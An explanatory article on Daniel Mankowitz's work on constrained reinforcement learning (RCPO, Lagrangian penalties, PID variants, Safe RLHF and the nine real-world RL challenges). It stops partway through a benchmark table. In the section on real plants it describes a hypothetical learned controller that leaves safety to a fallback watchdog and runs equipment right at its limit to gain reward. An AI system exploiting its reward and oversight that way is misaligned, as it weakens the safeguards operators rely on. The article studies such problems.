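# Daniel Mankowitz on safety constraints and real-world reinforcement learning

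## Who Daniel Mankowitz is, and what a safety constraint means in reinforcement learning

Daniel J. Mankowitz is a researcher in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. He did a doctorate at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, and then joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. His work on safety addresses the risk that a program trained only to earn reward will run a motor too hard or let a building overheat if doing so increases the reward. Mankowitz and various co-authors studied how to state limits on such behavior separately from the reward and how to train a program to stay within them.

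In these papers, "safety" has the narrow sense of keeping a measured quantity, such as torque or temperature, below a limit an engineer has chosen.

### From risk-aware skills to constraints

The CSAuthors bibliography page *Daniel J. Mankowitz* lists at least 45 papers between 2011 and 2024. The earliest are about mobile-phone coverage and robot vision. From 2014 most are about reinforcement learning, and at first they deal mostly with skills. A skill, also called an option, is a sequence of actions, such as dribbling a ball, that a program can select as a unit instead of choosing each small movement separately.

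In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016) built an attitude to risk into skills. In their football example, both teams want to be ahead at the whistle, but with ten minutes left a team that is a goal down should shoot from distance, while a team that is a goal up should keep the ball and waste time. Ordinary RL maximises the expected total reward, which is a poor fit for such a case. They instead maximised the probability that the total reaches a target before time runs out. They added the running total to the program's input and gave no reward until the last step, when the reward was 1 if the total had reached the target and 0 if it had not. The average of this reward is the probability of reaching the target, so standard training methods still apply. In a simulated RoboCup football game, the program learned to waste time when ahead.

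*Learning Robust Options* (Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different problem. A policy (the rule by which a trained program picks its actions) that lifts a box well with one robot arm may fail with an arm of another length, and factories do replace their robots with slightly different ones. Mankowitz and his colleagues therefore trained policies against an "uncertainty set", a collection of possible models of how the machine moves, and scored each policy by its expected reward under the worst model in the set. With simple linear features, even a policy trained without this worst-case method worked across different machines, which they attributed to the coarseness of the features. With deep neural networks, such a policy did not hold up, and worst-case training let the policy handle a much wider range of machines. The guarantee does not cover a machine unlike any of the models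 in the set.

Mankowitz's share of the credit for the constraint papers that followed varies. Chen Tessler, then at the Technion, is first author of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), which presents RCPO, an algorithm that learns how heavily to penalise violations. Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, at Google Brain in Paris, is first author of *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), which lists nine obstacles to practical RL. Mankowitz has a larger share in the 2020 papers. He, Dulac-Arnold and Nir Levine contributed equally to the benchmark study *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). He and Dan Calian contributed equally to two papers that present further algorithms. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient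 D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) deals with limits that somebody has set wrongly, and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) deals with machines that differ from the training model. A 2022 paper applied RL to live equipment in commercial cooling plants.

Other researchers still build on this work. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites both RCPO and the paper on differing machines, which shows that the problem is still under study but not that anyone runs the algorithms.

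### Applied work and public statements

Mankowitz's best-known result, AlphaDev, is not about safety constraints. AlphaDev, which Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) described in *Nature*, treats writing low-level code as a game and searches for programs that are correct and fast. Mankowitz says its sorting routines ran between 2% and 70% faster than existing ones, and Nature Asia reported that some are now in the standard C++ library. Mankowitz is the first named of the paper's seven equal contributors.

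He had a smaller part in two other projects. The bibliography dblp lists him among 19 authors, with Amol Mandhane first, on a 2022 video compression paper. It applied MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm first known for playing games, to deciding how many bits to use for each part of a video. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), with Rémi Munos as first author, is about fine-tuning large language models on human preferences. Co-author Mark Rowland summarises the method as approximating a Nash equilibrium in a game over preferences, which roughly means finding a model whose answers people prefer at least as often as those of any rival.

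The *Nature* paper of 7 June 2023 lists Mankowitz's affiliation as DeepMind, London. That is the latest dated affiliation available, and his position in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

Mankowitz's public record on safety consists of technical papers. The one solo interview found, The Naked Scientists' *AI writes code that runs 70% faster than ours*, is entirely about AlphaDev. It comes closest to safety in an exchange about goals. The interviewer compared AlphaDev to a runner whose only aim is the fastest lap, even if that means cutting across the middle of the track. Mankowitz agreed, and added that the designers define what winning means, which for AlphaDev was code that is correct as well as fast. He made a similar point to the news site TNW (2023): "We penalise it for making mistakes". In these remarks he explains how a reward works and takes no position on AI risk. In *AlphaDev discovers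 faster sorting algorithms*, a post for DeepMind, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) wrote about the energy and computing that better code could save. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold also gave the opening talk, *Introduction and Overview* (2020), at *The Challenges of Real World Reinforcement Learning*, a NeurIPS workshop on their nine obstacles. These sources give no basis for crediting Mankowitz with any view on catastrophic risk from AI.

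### A robot that has to walk

The constraint papers use a few concepts, which can all be explained with one example, a robot that must walk forward without wearing out its motors. Tessler and colleagues used simulated robots of this kind.

At each time step the robot is in some state, here the position and turning speed of every joint. The controller chooses an action, the torque (turning force) that each motor applies. The robot then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the controller receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to what they want, in this case forward speed. The policy maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions, and is usually a neural network.

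The return is the total reward over an episode, one run from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less. If rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. Because chance plays a part, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Training therefore adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

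This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what comes next. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that this is often not true of real machines, because their sensors do not measure everything that matters.

Nothing in the definition mentions wear. If the fastest gait runs the motors near their maximum, a successful training run will find that gait.

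### Adding the limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps all of this and adds a second number at each step, the cost, which measures how far the action uses up or breaks a limit. For the walking robot the cost is the torque. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost, and β for the highest expected cost allowed. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ β.

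This framework is much older than Mankowitz's work. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Tessler and colleagues list uses in electricity grids, networking and finance as well as robotics. A machine with several limits has a separate cost and β for each one.

As an invented example, suppose the robot can learn three gaits. A sprint has a return of 100 and uses 40% of maximum torque on average, a walk has a return of 70 and uses 24%, and a shuffle has a return of 20 and uses 5%. If β is 25%, the sprint exceeds the limit and is excluded regardless of its return, because the CMDP compares returns only among policies that meet the limit. The walk is the best policy because it has a higher return than the shuffle.

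The cost of an episode can be a plain total, a discounted total or an average per step. The two 2020 algorithms start from a discounted total. Taken literally, with γ at 0.99, this means a unit of torque at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a unit at the start, so a discounted total seems a poor measure of wear. Tessler and colleagues instead limited their robots' average torque per step.

### An average is not a rule for every step

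The constraint C(π) ≤ β is weaker, in two respects, than a guarantee that the robot will never exceed the limit.

An average over time can hide a spike. If the robot uses full torque for 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode and 10% of it for the other 900, the average is 19%, which is under a limit of 25%. That may be acceptable if the danger is slow wear, but if a short burst at full power burns out the motor, the constraint has been satisfied without protecting it.

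The expectation also averages over episodes. Suppose the controller chose at random at the start of each run, sprinting with probability 1/16 and walking otherwise. Its expected torque would be exactly 25%, which meets the limit, and its expected return would be nearly 72, slightly higher than if it always walked. Under the CMDP this is the better policy, even though an average of one run in sixteen uses 40%.

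A stricter rule would require the cost to stay under its ceiling at every step of every episode. Some methods aim for this. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe "safety layers", extra components added to a network, which have allowed programs to learn a task with no violations, even during training. They contrast these with RCPO and similar methods, which break the limit while learning and respect it only once training is over. Such violations are tolerable in a simulator, but much less so when the program learns on a company's only machine. However, the safety-layer method that Tessler and colleagues compare with theirs relies on prior knowledge and cannot handle a limit on an average.

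The choice of cost can bring the two kinds of limit closer together. If the cost is 1 for an episode that ends in a crash and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, and a β of 0.01 allows one crash in a hundred episodes on average. Setting β to zero would in principle forbid crashes, but there may then be no policy that meets the limit for a learning algorithm to find. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) aimed for a policy that never takes certain forbidden actions, but its cost came from a neural network whose output was always above zero, so no policy could have an expected cost of exactly zero. The paper instead used a very small positive limit and trained the policy to meet it with the RCPO method.

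Limits can also be hard or soft. Calian and colleagues define a hard constraint as one that any acceptable solution must meet, and a soft constraint as one that a solution may break for a penalty. A CMDP's limit is hard in this sense, but it applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it in full and still have very bad moments.

### The common shortcut

Many practitioners build the limit into the reward instead of using a CMDP. They choose a penalty weight λ before training and replace each step's reward r with r − λc, where c is the step's cost. The papers call this reward shaping, though "fixed-weight penalty" is more exact. It is appealing because any ordinary RL algorithm can train on the altered reward without modification. Standard benchmarks already do something similar. In the simulated Humanoid task, as Tessler and colleagues describe it, the reward combines forward speed, a bonus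 for staying alive, and penalties for energy use and for the force of the feet hitting the floor, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

The difficulty is that β no longer appears in the problem. An engineer may find a motor's torque limit on a data sheet, but no data sheet gives the exchange rate between torque and speed. For each of the three invented gaits above, the table subtracts λ times the average torque (as a fraction of the maximum) from the return.

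| Gait | Return | Average torque | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 200 | Score at λ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 0.40 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| Walk | 70 | 0.24 | 46 | 22 | −2 |
| Shuffle | 20 | 0.05 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

At a weight of 100, the sprint scores highest and the robot breaks the limit. At 300, the shuffle scores highest, and the robot stays far below the limit but hardly moves. Only weights between about 188 and 263 produce the walk. That range also depends on the units of the reward. Measuring distance in decimetres instead of metres multiplies every return by ten, so the right weight is also ten times larger, even though the motors and the limit haven't changed.

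With three known gaits, finding the window takes a minute of arithmetic. In practice nobody has the table in advance, and checking whether a candidate weight produces a policy that meets the limit requires a complete training run. Tessler and colleagues also found that a weight which gives satisfactory behaviour on one simulated robot can fail catastrophically on another.

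## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization: learning how heavily to penalise violations

A penalty weight chosen by hand has to fit the task, and Tessler and colleagues show that the same weight can be too light for one robot and too heavy for another. With λ fixed at 0.1, their simulated humanoid still used 28.5% of maximum torque, above its 25% limit. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the same weight brought torque down to about 14% but cut the reward from 2,989.5 to −0.4. They add that a policy's return grows as it learns, so a weight that suits the end of training may be far too heavy at the beginning, when the policy earns little reward. The robot can then learn to keep its torque low and nothing else. RCPO is meant to avoid both problems by adjusting the weight while the policy trains.

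### Putting the limit back into the problem

RCPO starts from the Lagrangian, a standard device for optimising under constraints. It turns the CMDP into

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of [R(π) − λ(C(π) − β)].

The policy π maximises the bracketed expression, and λ minimises it. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, C(π) − β is positive and raising λ lowers the expression indefinitely, so the policy cannot be a solution. If the cost is below the limit, C(π) − β is negative and the expression is smallest at λ = 0, which leaves only the return. At a solution, λ is therefore above zero only if the cost equals the limit.

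The engineer now supplies only β, and the algorithm learns λ during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation". If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising. The later MetaL algorithm addresses this case.

### Three updates at three speeds

RCPO builds on actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward the policy will collect from each state onwards. Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher predicted reward.

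In RCPO the critic learns the value of r − λc, the reward minus the current penalty, and in theory it learns fastest. The policy follows the critic's predictions more slowly. Slowest of all is the penalty weight, which follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − β)),

where C is the measured cost and η is a step size. Because λ barely moves while the policy adapts, the policy has time to respond to one price before the price changes. In the robot experiments the step size for λ was 600 times smaller than the policy's.

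In an invented example, the cost limit β is 0.25, the measured cost is 0.30, the penalty weight λ is 0.4 and its step size η is 2. The cost is 0.05 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.1 to 0.5. A step with reward 1 and cost 0.3 now counts as 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, down from 0.88. If the updated policy lowers the cost to 0.22, λ drops by 0.06 to 0.44.

The critic and λ use different measures of cost. A critic can learn a discounted total efficiently because the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. An average over a whole episode has no such recursive form. Tessler and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the discounted total of the costs, as a substitute for the true cost, and updated λ from the true cost, measured over complete episodes. The critic's estimates guide how the policy changes to reduce cost, and λ determines how heavily that cost is penalised.

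The two can conflict. Suppose a robot uses 10% of maximum torque for 200 steps and 40% for the next 800. Its average is 34%, which breaks a 25% limit. With γ at 0.99, however, the first 200 steps carry about 87% of the weight, so its discounted total equals that of a robot using a steady 14%, and is lower than that of one using a steady, permissible 24%. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), who cite RCPO in *ACPO*, raise this objection to discounted costs in general, arguing that such costs favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Actor-critic training reduces the problem because it also updates the policy from later states, where the heavy torque is no longer far off.

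### The convergence theorem and its assumption

Tessler and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that meets the limit. The most important assumption is that every local minimum of the stand-in cost meets the true limit. (A local minimum is a policy for which no small change reduces the stand-in cost.) The proof needs this assumption because, as λ grows, the penalty outweighs the reward. Training then amounts to reducing the stand-in cost, and it may stop at any local minimum.

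The assumption is plausible for torque. A robot that applies no torque has the lowest possible cost by either measure, and Tessler and colleagues say it is enough if training can reach such a policy from any starting point. But nobody can check every local minimum of a neural network, and a clumsy gait might be one if every small change to it raised the torque. The assumption is also harder to defend where doing nothing is dangerous, as with a drone that falls when its motors stop. Tessler and colleagues concede in the appendix that the stand-in is no longer reliable if the assumption fails. Training could use the true cost throughout, but learning would be noisier and need more samples.

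Even where the theorem holds, it applies only in the limit of training. It also doesn't guarantee the best permissible policy, so a robot that never moves would satisfy it. Guaranteeing the best one would take stricter assumptions, such as convexity, which according to the paper do not hold in practice.

The experiments also depart from the theory. The proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, and the critic's must be the largest. In the robot experiments, the critic's step size was half the policy's. The step size for λ did shrink, "in order to avoid oscillations", but so slowly that applying the decay a million times would reduce it by only 0.1%.

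RCPO does not make training itself safe. The robots began with λ at zero, so their first policies were not penalised for torque. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) cite RCPO's convergence proof and point out that when λ adjusts slowly, many policies can break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### A Mars rover and six robots

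The first test was a small grid on which a rover must drive from the top left corner to the top right. Rocks lie in between, and the shorter routes pass more of them. The rover moves in the chosen direction 95% of the time and at random otherwise. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and hitting a rock ends the episode. The constraint limited the probability of a crash to 1% or 50%. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with direct optimisation of the Lagrangian, which also learns λ but has no critic for the penalty. RCPO learned faster and varied less between runs at both limits, which supports using the stand-in cost. Because both methods learn λ, the test does not show whether learning it is better than fixing it.

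In the robot experiments, six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping average torque below 25% of the maximum. The experiments compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows RCPO beside the highest-scoring fixed weight that met the torque limit.

| Robot | Fixed weight | Torque | Reward | RCPO torque | RCPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 | 24% | 72.7 |
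| Humanoid | none met the limit | – | – | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26% | 1,138.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |

The Swimmer results are the strongest evidence for RCPO. The only fixed penalty weight that met the torque limit left the robot almost motionless, while RCPO used nearly all the permitted torque and earned six times the reward. On Humanoid, only RCPO met the limit.

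On the other three robots in the lower half of the table, RCPO exceeded the limit by between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points. Tessler and colleagues call such results "near feasible", which is reasonable for wear on a motor but would not be for a limit with no safety margin. The Walker2d result was worse. With no penalty, the robot already met the limit and earned 3,364.1, so the ideal λ was zero. RCPO earned less than a fifth of that and also broke the limit. They call Walker2d an exception but do not explain it. Perhaps early, wasteful gaits drove λ up and the policy then settled into a poor gait.

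The comparison also favours RCPO because the fixed weights tested against it, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, are at least a factor of 1,000 apart, and a finer search might have found good ones. Some results look like noise. On Swimmer, for example, torque was higher with the smallest penalty (37.4%) than with no penalty (30.4%). The experiments do show that RCPO, with the same settings, came close to the limit or below it on six different robots without a separate search for each.

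Because the limit was there only to protect the motors, nothing in these tests concerned falls, collisions or people.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The main alternative, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), was published a year earlier by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017). It is designed to keep every policy during training within the limit, not only the final one. At each update, CPO searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. It computes the multiplier from scratch each time, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind as the policy changes.

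The guarantee is approximate. If δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ), then after an update

C(new policy) ≤ β + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound has practical force only when ε is very small.

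CPO did better in tests than the bound suggests. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO held the cost close to the limit, whereas a learned multiplier like RCPO's often corrected too much or too little. A four-legged robot with the learned multiplier roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but substantially reduced its reward. Fixed penalties did no better. On the four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to massive violations, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. That result supports Tessler and colleagues' complaint with a different algorithm and task.

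Tessler and colleagues did not run CPO on their robots because it handles limits on discounted totals, and theirs were on averages and probabilities. They suggested combining CPO with their own method. CPO is also harder to implement and does not always perform better. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which simple learned-weight methods matched or beat it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots must avoid hazards.

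### Why the penalty weight oscillates

The rule for λ adds up past violations, which makes the cost oscillate around the limit. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. λ then falls and is at its lowest when the cost climbs back to the limit, so the cost overshoots again. The same pattern occurs in integral control, where a controller reacts only to accumulated error.

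Stooke and colleagues borrowed the engineers' remedy, the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), and set

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the same kind of update as RCPO's. The proportional term responds as soon as the cost crosses the limit, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the swings and kept rewards high. Raising K_I alone also stopped the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward.

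The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, even though the best policy does not. Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO as unaffected by that scale, but Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten dramatically changed the course of learning. Rescaling the reward and cost terms to equal strength removed nearly all of the difference.

PID control adds more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. *LOCU* (2026) tested it on a task with several limits at once and found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of settings. Researchers have since proposed replacements. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both the classic and the PID rule as special cases, though its tests are all in simulation. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026),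 in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the trouble to the Lagrangian itself. For a fixed policy the bracket is a straight line in λ, so the exact best response is zero if the cost is under the limit and the maximum if it is over. They changed the objective so that the best response varies smoothly.

The simple rule did better in the broadest recent comparison than this history would suggest. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), who cite RCPO as an example of the simple rule, trained 2,480 policies on eight simulated tasks. They compared a well-chosen fixed weight, the simple rule and a PID rule at two limits per task. The simple rule kept average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, and the other two methods did so in 9 each. The researchers tried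 only one PID setting, with no derivative term, so the results don't show how PID control performs in general. They conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the limit. They also warn that individual runs can break a limit that the average meets, and ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Learned penalties in language models

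The same mathematics has spread to language models, largely through other work. Developers commonly tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well on it. A single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, but the two can conflict, since the most complete answer to a request for help with a crime is also the most harmful.

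In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. They maximised expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, using a multiplier, λ, that rises when average cost is too high. They updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero. *Safe RLHF* shares this technique with RCPO but does not descend from it. The paper does not cite RCPO, and it credits its objective to a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues and the Lagrangian method to a textbook by Bertsekas.

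After three rounds of training, annotators judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful on a test set, down from 53.08%. The learned weight doesn't account for all of this drop, because the researchers also collected new adversarial prompts between rounds. A separate experiment with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates its effect. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the best, 1 and 2, did worse than the learned weight in GPT-4 evaluations.

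The limit is weaker here than it was for the robots. Torque in a simulator is known exactly, but harm is estimated by a cost model, and the model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe. The limit also applies to the average cost across answers. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every answer, then relaxed it because RL could not easily enforce it. Their costs can be negative, so nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average zero and would meet a limit of zero, even though one answer is very harmful.

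Later methods address this weakness and the burden of training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method makes the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes returning to a fixed penalty.

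Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) write in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that fixed weights are still common in training large models. They added learned multipliers to GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Computing r − λc before dividing by the spread causes a problem because the spread depends on λ, so raising the weight on one limit also changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other limit. Girgis and colleagues instead standardised the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This made the multipliers and the enforcement of limits more stable in tests on a grid world, simulated driving and mathematical reasoning. Their limits are rates, such as breaking a rule in at most 1% of episodes, which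 are easier to choose than a threshold on a cost model's score. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since adapted the approach to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions.

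## Nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, and the benchmark built to test them

RCPO's robots trained in a simulator, where they could strain their motors and start again without harming any hardware. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argued that such conditions largely explain why RL had done so well in games and simulations but had spread slowly to real equipment. A simulator supplies practically unlimited data, behaves cleanly and often predictably, and isn't damaged by bad actions. A real system is noisy, changes over time, and is usually slow or expensive to run.

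A better simulator would help, but many systems are very hard to simulate. The cooling plant of a data centre is too complex to model properly, and a robot arm that must assemble arbitrary objects faces too many different situations. Without a good simulator, the program must learn from the real system's data and try out actions on that system, so its designers cannot ignore safety during training.

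### The list

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues identified nine challenges in moving reinforcement learning from simulators to real systems, such as the pumps, fans and chillers that cool a data centre.

1. Learning from logs: the first policy has to come from records of the old controller.
2. Limited samples: there is one plant, it runs in real time, and every experiment has consequences.
3. Many inputs and outputs: the program reads a large number of sensors and adjusts many settings at once.
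4. Safety constraints: the servers must never, or only rarely, get too hot.
5. Partial observability and change: no sensor measures the build-up in a pipe, and pumps lose efficiency with age.
6. Unclear or competing goals: the operators want low energy use, little wear and steady temperatures, but cannot say how much of one they would trade for another.
7. Explainability: the operators want to know why the program has just switched off a chiller.
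8. Real-time decisions: new settings must be ready each time the plant needs them, here every few minutes.
9. Delays: colder water takes time to reach the servers.

Todd Hester, a co-author of the list, had named four of the nine obstacles for robots in a 2013 paper with Peter Stone: limited samples, many inputs and outputs, delays, and real-time decisions. Safety was not among them. The list of nine comes from the researchers' own experience of applying RL, not from a systematic study of failed projects. They suggested that an algorithm that handles all nine would suit a vast number of real problems.

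### Why safety is harder on a real plant

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues state the safety challenge as a CMDP, but a real plant adds several practical problems.

The limits apply while the program is learning as well as afterwards, because the plant has no separate copy for training. RCPO breaks limits during training, so it is a poor fit unless most of the training can happen elsewhere.

Logs are little help in learning to avoid violations because they contain few of them. A well-run plant seldom overheats, so its records have few examples of overheating or of what leads up to it, and the better the old controller was, the fewer there are. Data centres still have this problem. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports that records from routine, rule-based control have little variety, which makes it hard to train a policy from them.

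Operators also take many limits for granted and never state them. An engineer who has always kept humidity within a certain range may not think to mention it, and a CMDP with no constraint on humidity permits any level. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point to "budgeted" decision processes, in which the program learns a policy for every possible level of a limit. The operator can then choose a level after seeing how much each one would reduce performance. This helps when the operator is unsure where to set a limit, but not when nobody has mentioned the limit.

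Many plants have a watchdog, a simple fallback controller that takes over if the main one breaks a limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say the learned policy should not rely on it because, as they argued in 2020, a program without information about the limits may settle on a solution that leaves safety to the watchdog. If the watchdog cools the servers whenever they get too hot, and the program loses no reward when that happens, the program can save energy by running the plant right at the temperature limit. The emergency device then becomes part of normal operation, with no backup if it fails. They did not test this argument experimentally, and it is not an argument against having a watchdog.

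Later work on cooling does put protection outside the policy. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark modelled on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, includes a plan for "guardrails" that would stop the program from breaking temperature or power limits. Before going live, the program would also run in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions from live data but nobody carries them out. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy by imitation and then corrects its unsafe actions. This method produced far fewer temperature violations than a penalty in the reward and still saved substantial power. Outside correction can evidently work well, though the 2020 warning still applies if the policy's training doesn't account for the corrections.

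To measure safety, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose counting violations separately for each constraint, both during training and in use. Suppose two controllers each break a limit 20 times in a month. One lets the humidity drift out of range 20 times, while the other does so twice and overheats the servers 18 times. Separate counts show this difference, whereas a single total makes the controllers look equally safe. Counting violations still doesn't measure their severity, so exceeding a temperature limit by one degree counts the same as exceeding it by twenty.

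### Four obstacles that make safety worse

Four of the other challenges directly affect safety. Samples are limited, so the program has to learn from a mistake without repeating it many times. Operators will also want to know how a new policy would perform before they let it run. Researchers can estimate this from the old controller's logs, but the estimate gets harder the more the two policies differ, so the policies that could bring the largest improvement may be the hardest to check in advance.

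Because of partial observability, a system can violate a limit even when the program controlling it hasn't changed. Settings that kept the servers cool last year may not do so once a pump has worn down, and a faulty thermometer can show a safe temperature while the servers overheat.

Poorly specified rewards are connected to the problem of unstated limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that when a program is trained to improve one measure, people discover others they also need to protect. For example, a program rewarded only for saving energy might switch the chillers on and off so often that they wear out, and only then would the operators realise they needed to limit switching.

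Explainability matters because a good policy may do something unexpected. An operator who doesn't understand why the program shut down a chiller cannot tell a clever saving from the start of a failure. Operators also need explanations to trace the cause after a failure.

### The 2020 experiments

To study the challenges separately, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the Real-world RL suite, an open-source set of simulated control tasks to which researchers can add delays, noise, faulty sensors, limits and other difficulties. They tested two strong algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Both train an actor and a critic, but D4PG learns a single action for each state, while DMPO learns a probability distribution over actions. In one task, the algorithm had to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart ("cart-pole"). In the other three, it had to make a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot walk.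 Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes on each task, with five random seeds.

Some difficulties mattered much more than others. Meaningless extra inputs had little effect on final performance. Except on the humanoid, delaying the reward did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps. Performance fell much sooner when observations or actions were delayed. Policies trained on one version of a robot often failed completely when its dimensions or friction changed. When the algorithms had to learn from fixed logs, D4PG failed on every task. A method designed to learn from logs did reasonably well on the two-legged and four-legged robots, but not on the humanoid or cart-pole.

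For the safety challenge, the cart-pole task had three constraints. The cart had to stay within a stretch of track, its acceleration had to stay below a maximum, and the pole had to avoid turning too fast when nearly upright. A "safety coefficient" between 0 and 1 sets how strict the constraints are, with 1 the most lenient. Violations increased as the coefficient fell. They also clustered at certain moments, such as when the cart was moving back and forth to swing the pole up.

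However, the agents in this test were trained only on the task, without regard to the constraints. The results show how often such agents violate the constraints, but do not measure how well an algorithm could learn to respect them.

A further test did give the agents a reason to comply. It replaced the task reward with a mixture,

mixed reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × number of constraints satisfied,

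where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Raising w soon reduced violations, but raising it too far ruined performance on the task. An invented example shows why. Suppose a cart that balances the pole earns a task reward of 0.9 per step and satisfies two of the three constraints, while a cart that stands still with the pole hanging down earns nothing but satisfies all three. Standing still scores higher once w exceeds about 0.47.

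This is the familiar problem with a fixed-weight penalty. In their experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues show the weakness of mixing constraints into the reward. They conclude that reasoning explicitly about constraints is better, but they did not test this by running RCPO or any other constrained algorithm.

### What the combined benchmark measures

The best-known result comes from applying many of the difficulties at once, at three levels. At the "easy" level, actions and observations arrive three steps late and rewards ten steps late. There is slight noise, each sensor has a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and the robot's physical properties vary. Each difficulty alone had left performance close to its best. The table shows D4PG's average return, out of a maximum of 1,000.

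| Task | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 859.63 | 482.32 | 175.47 | 108.2 |
| Two-legged walker | 983.24 | 514.44 | 75.49 | 59.85 |
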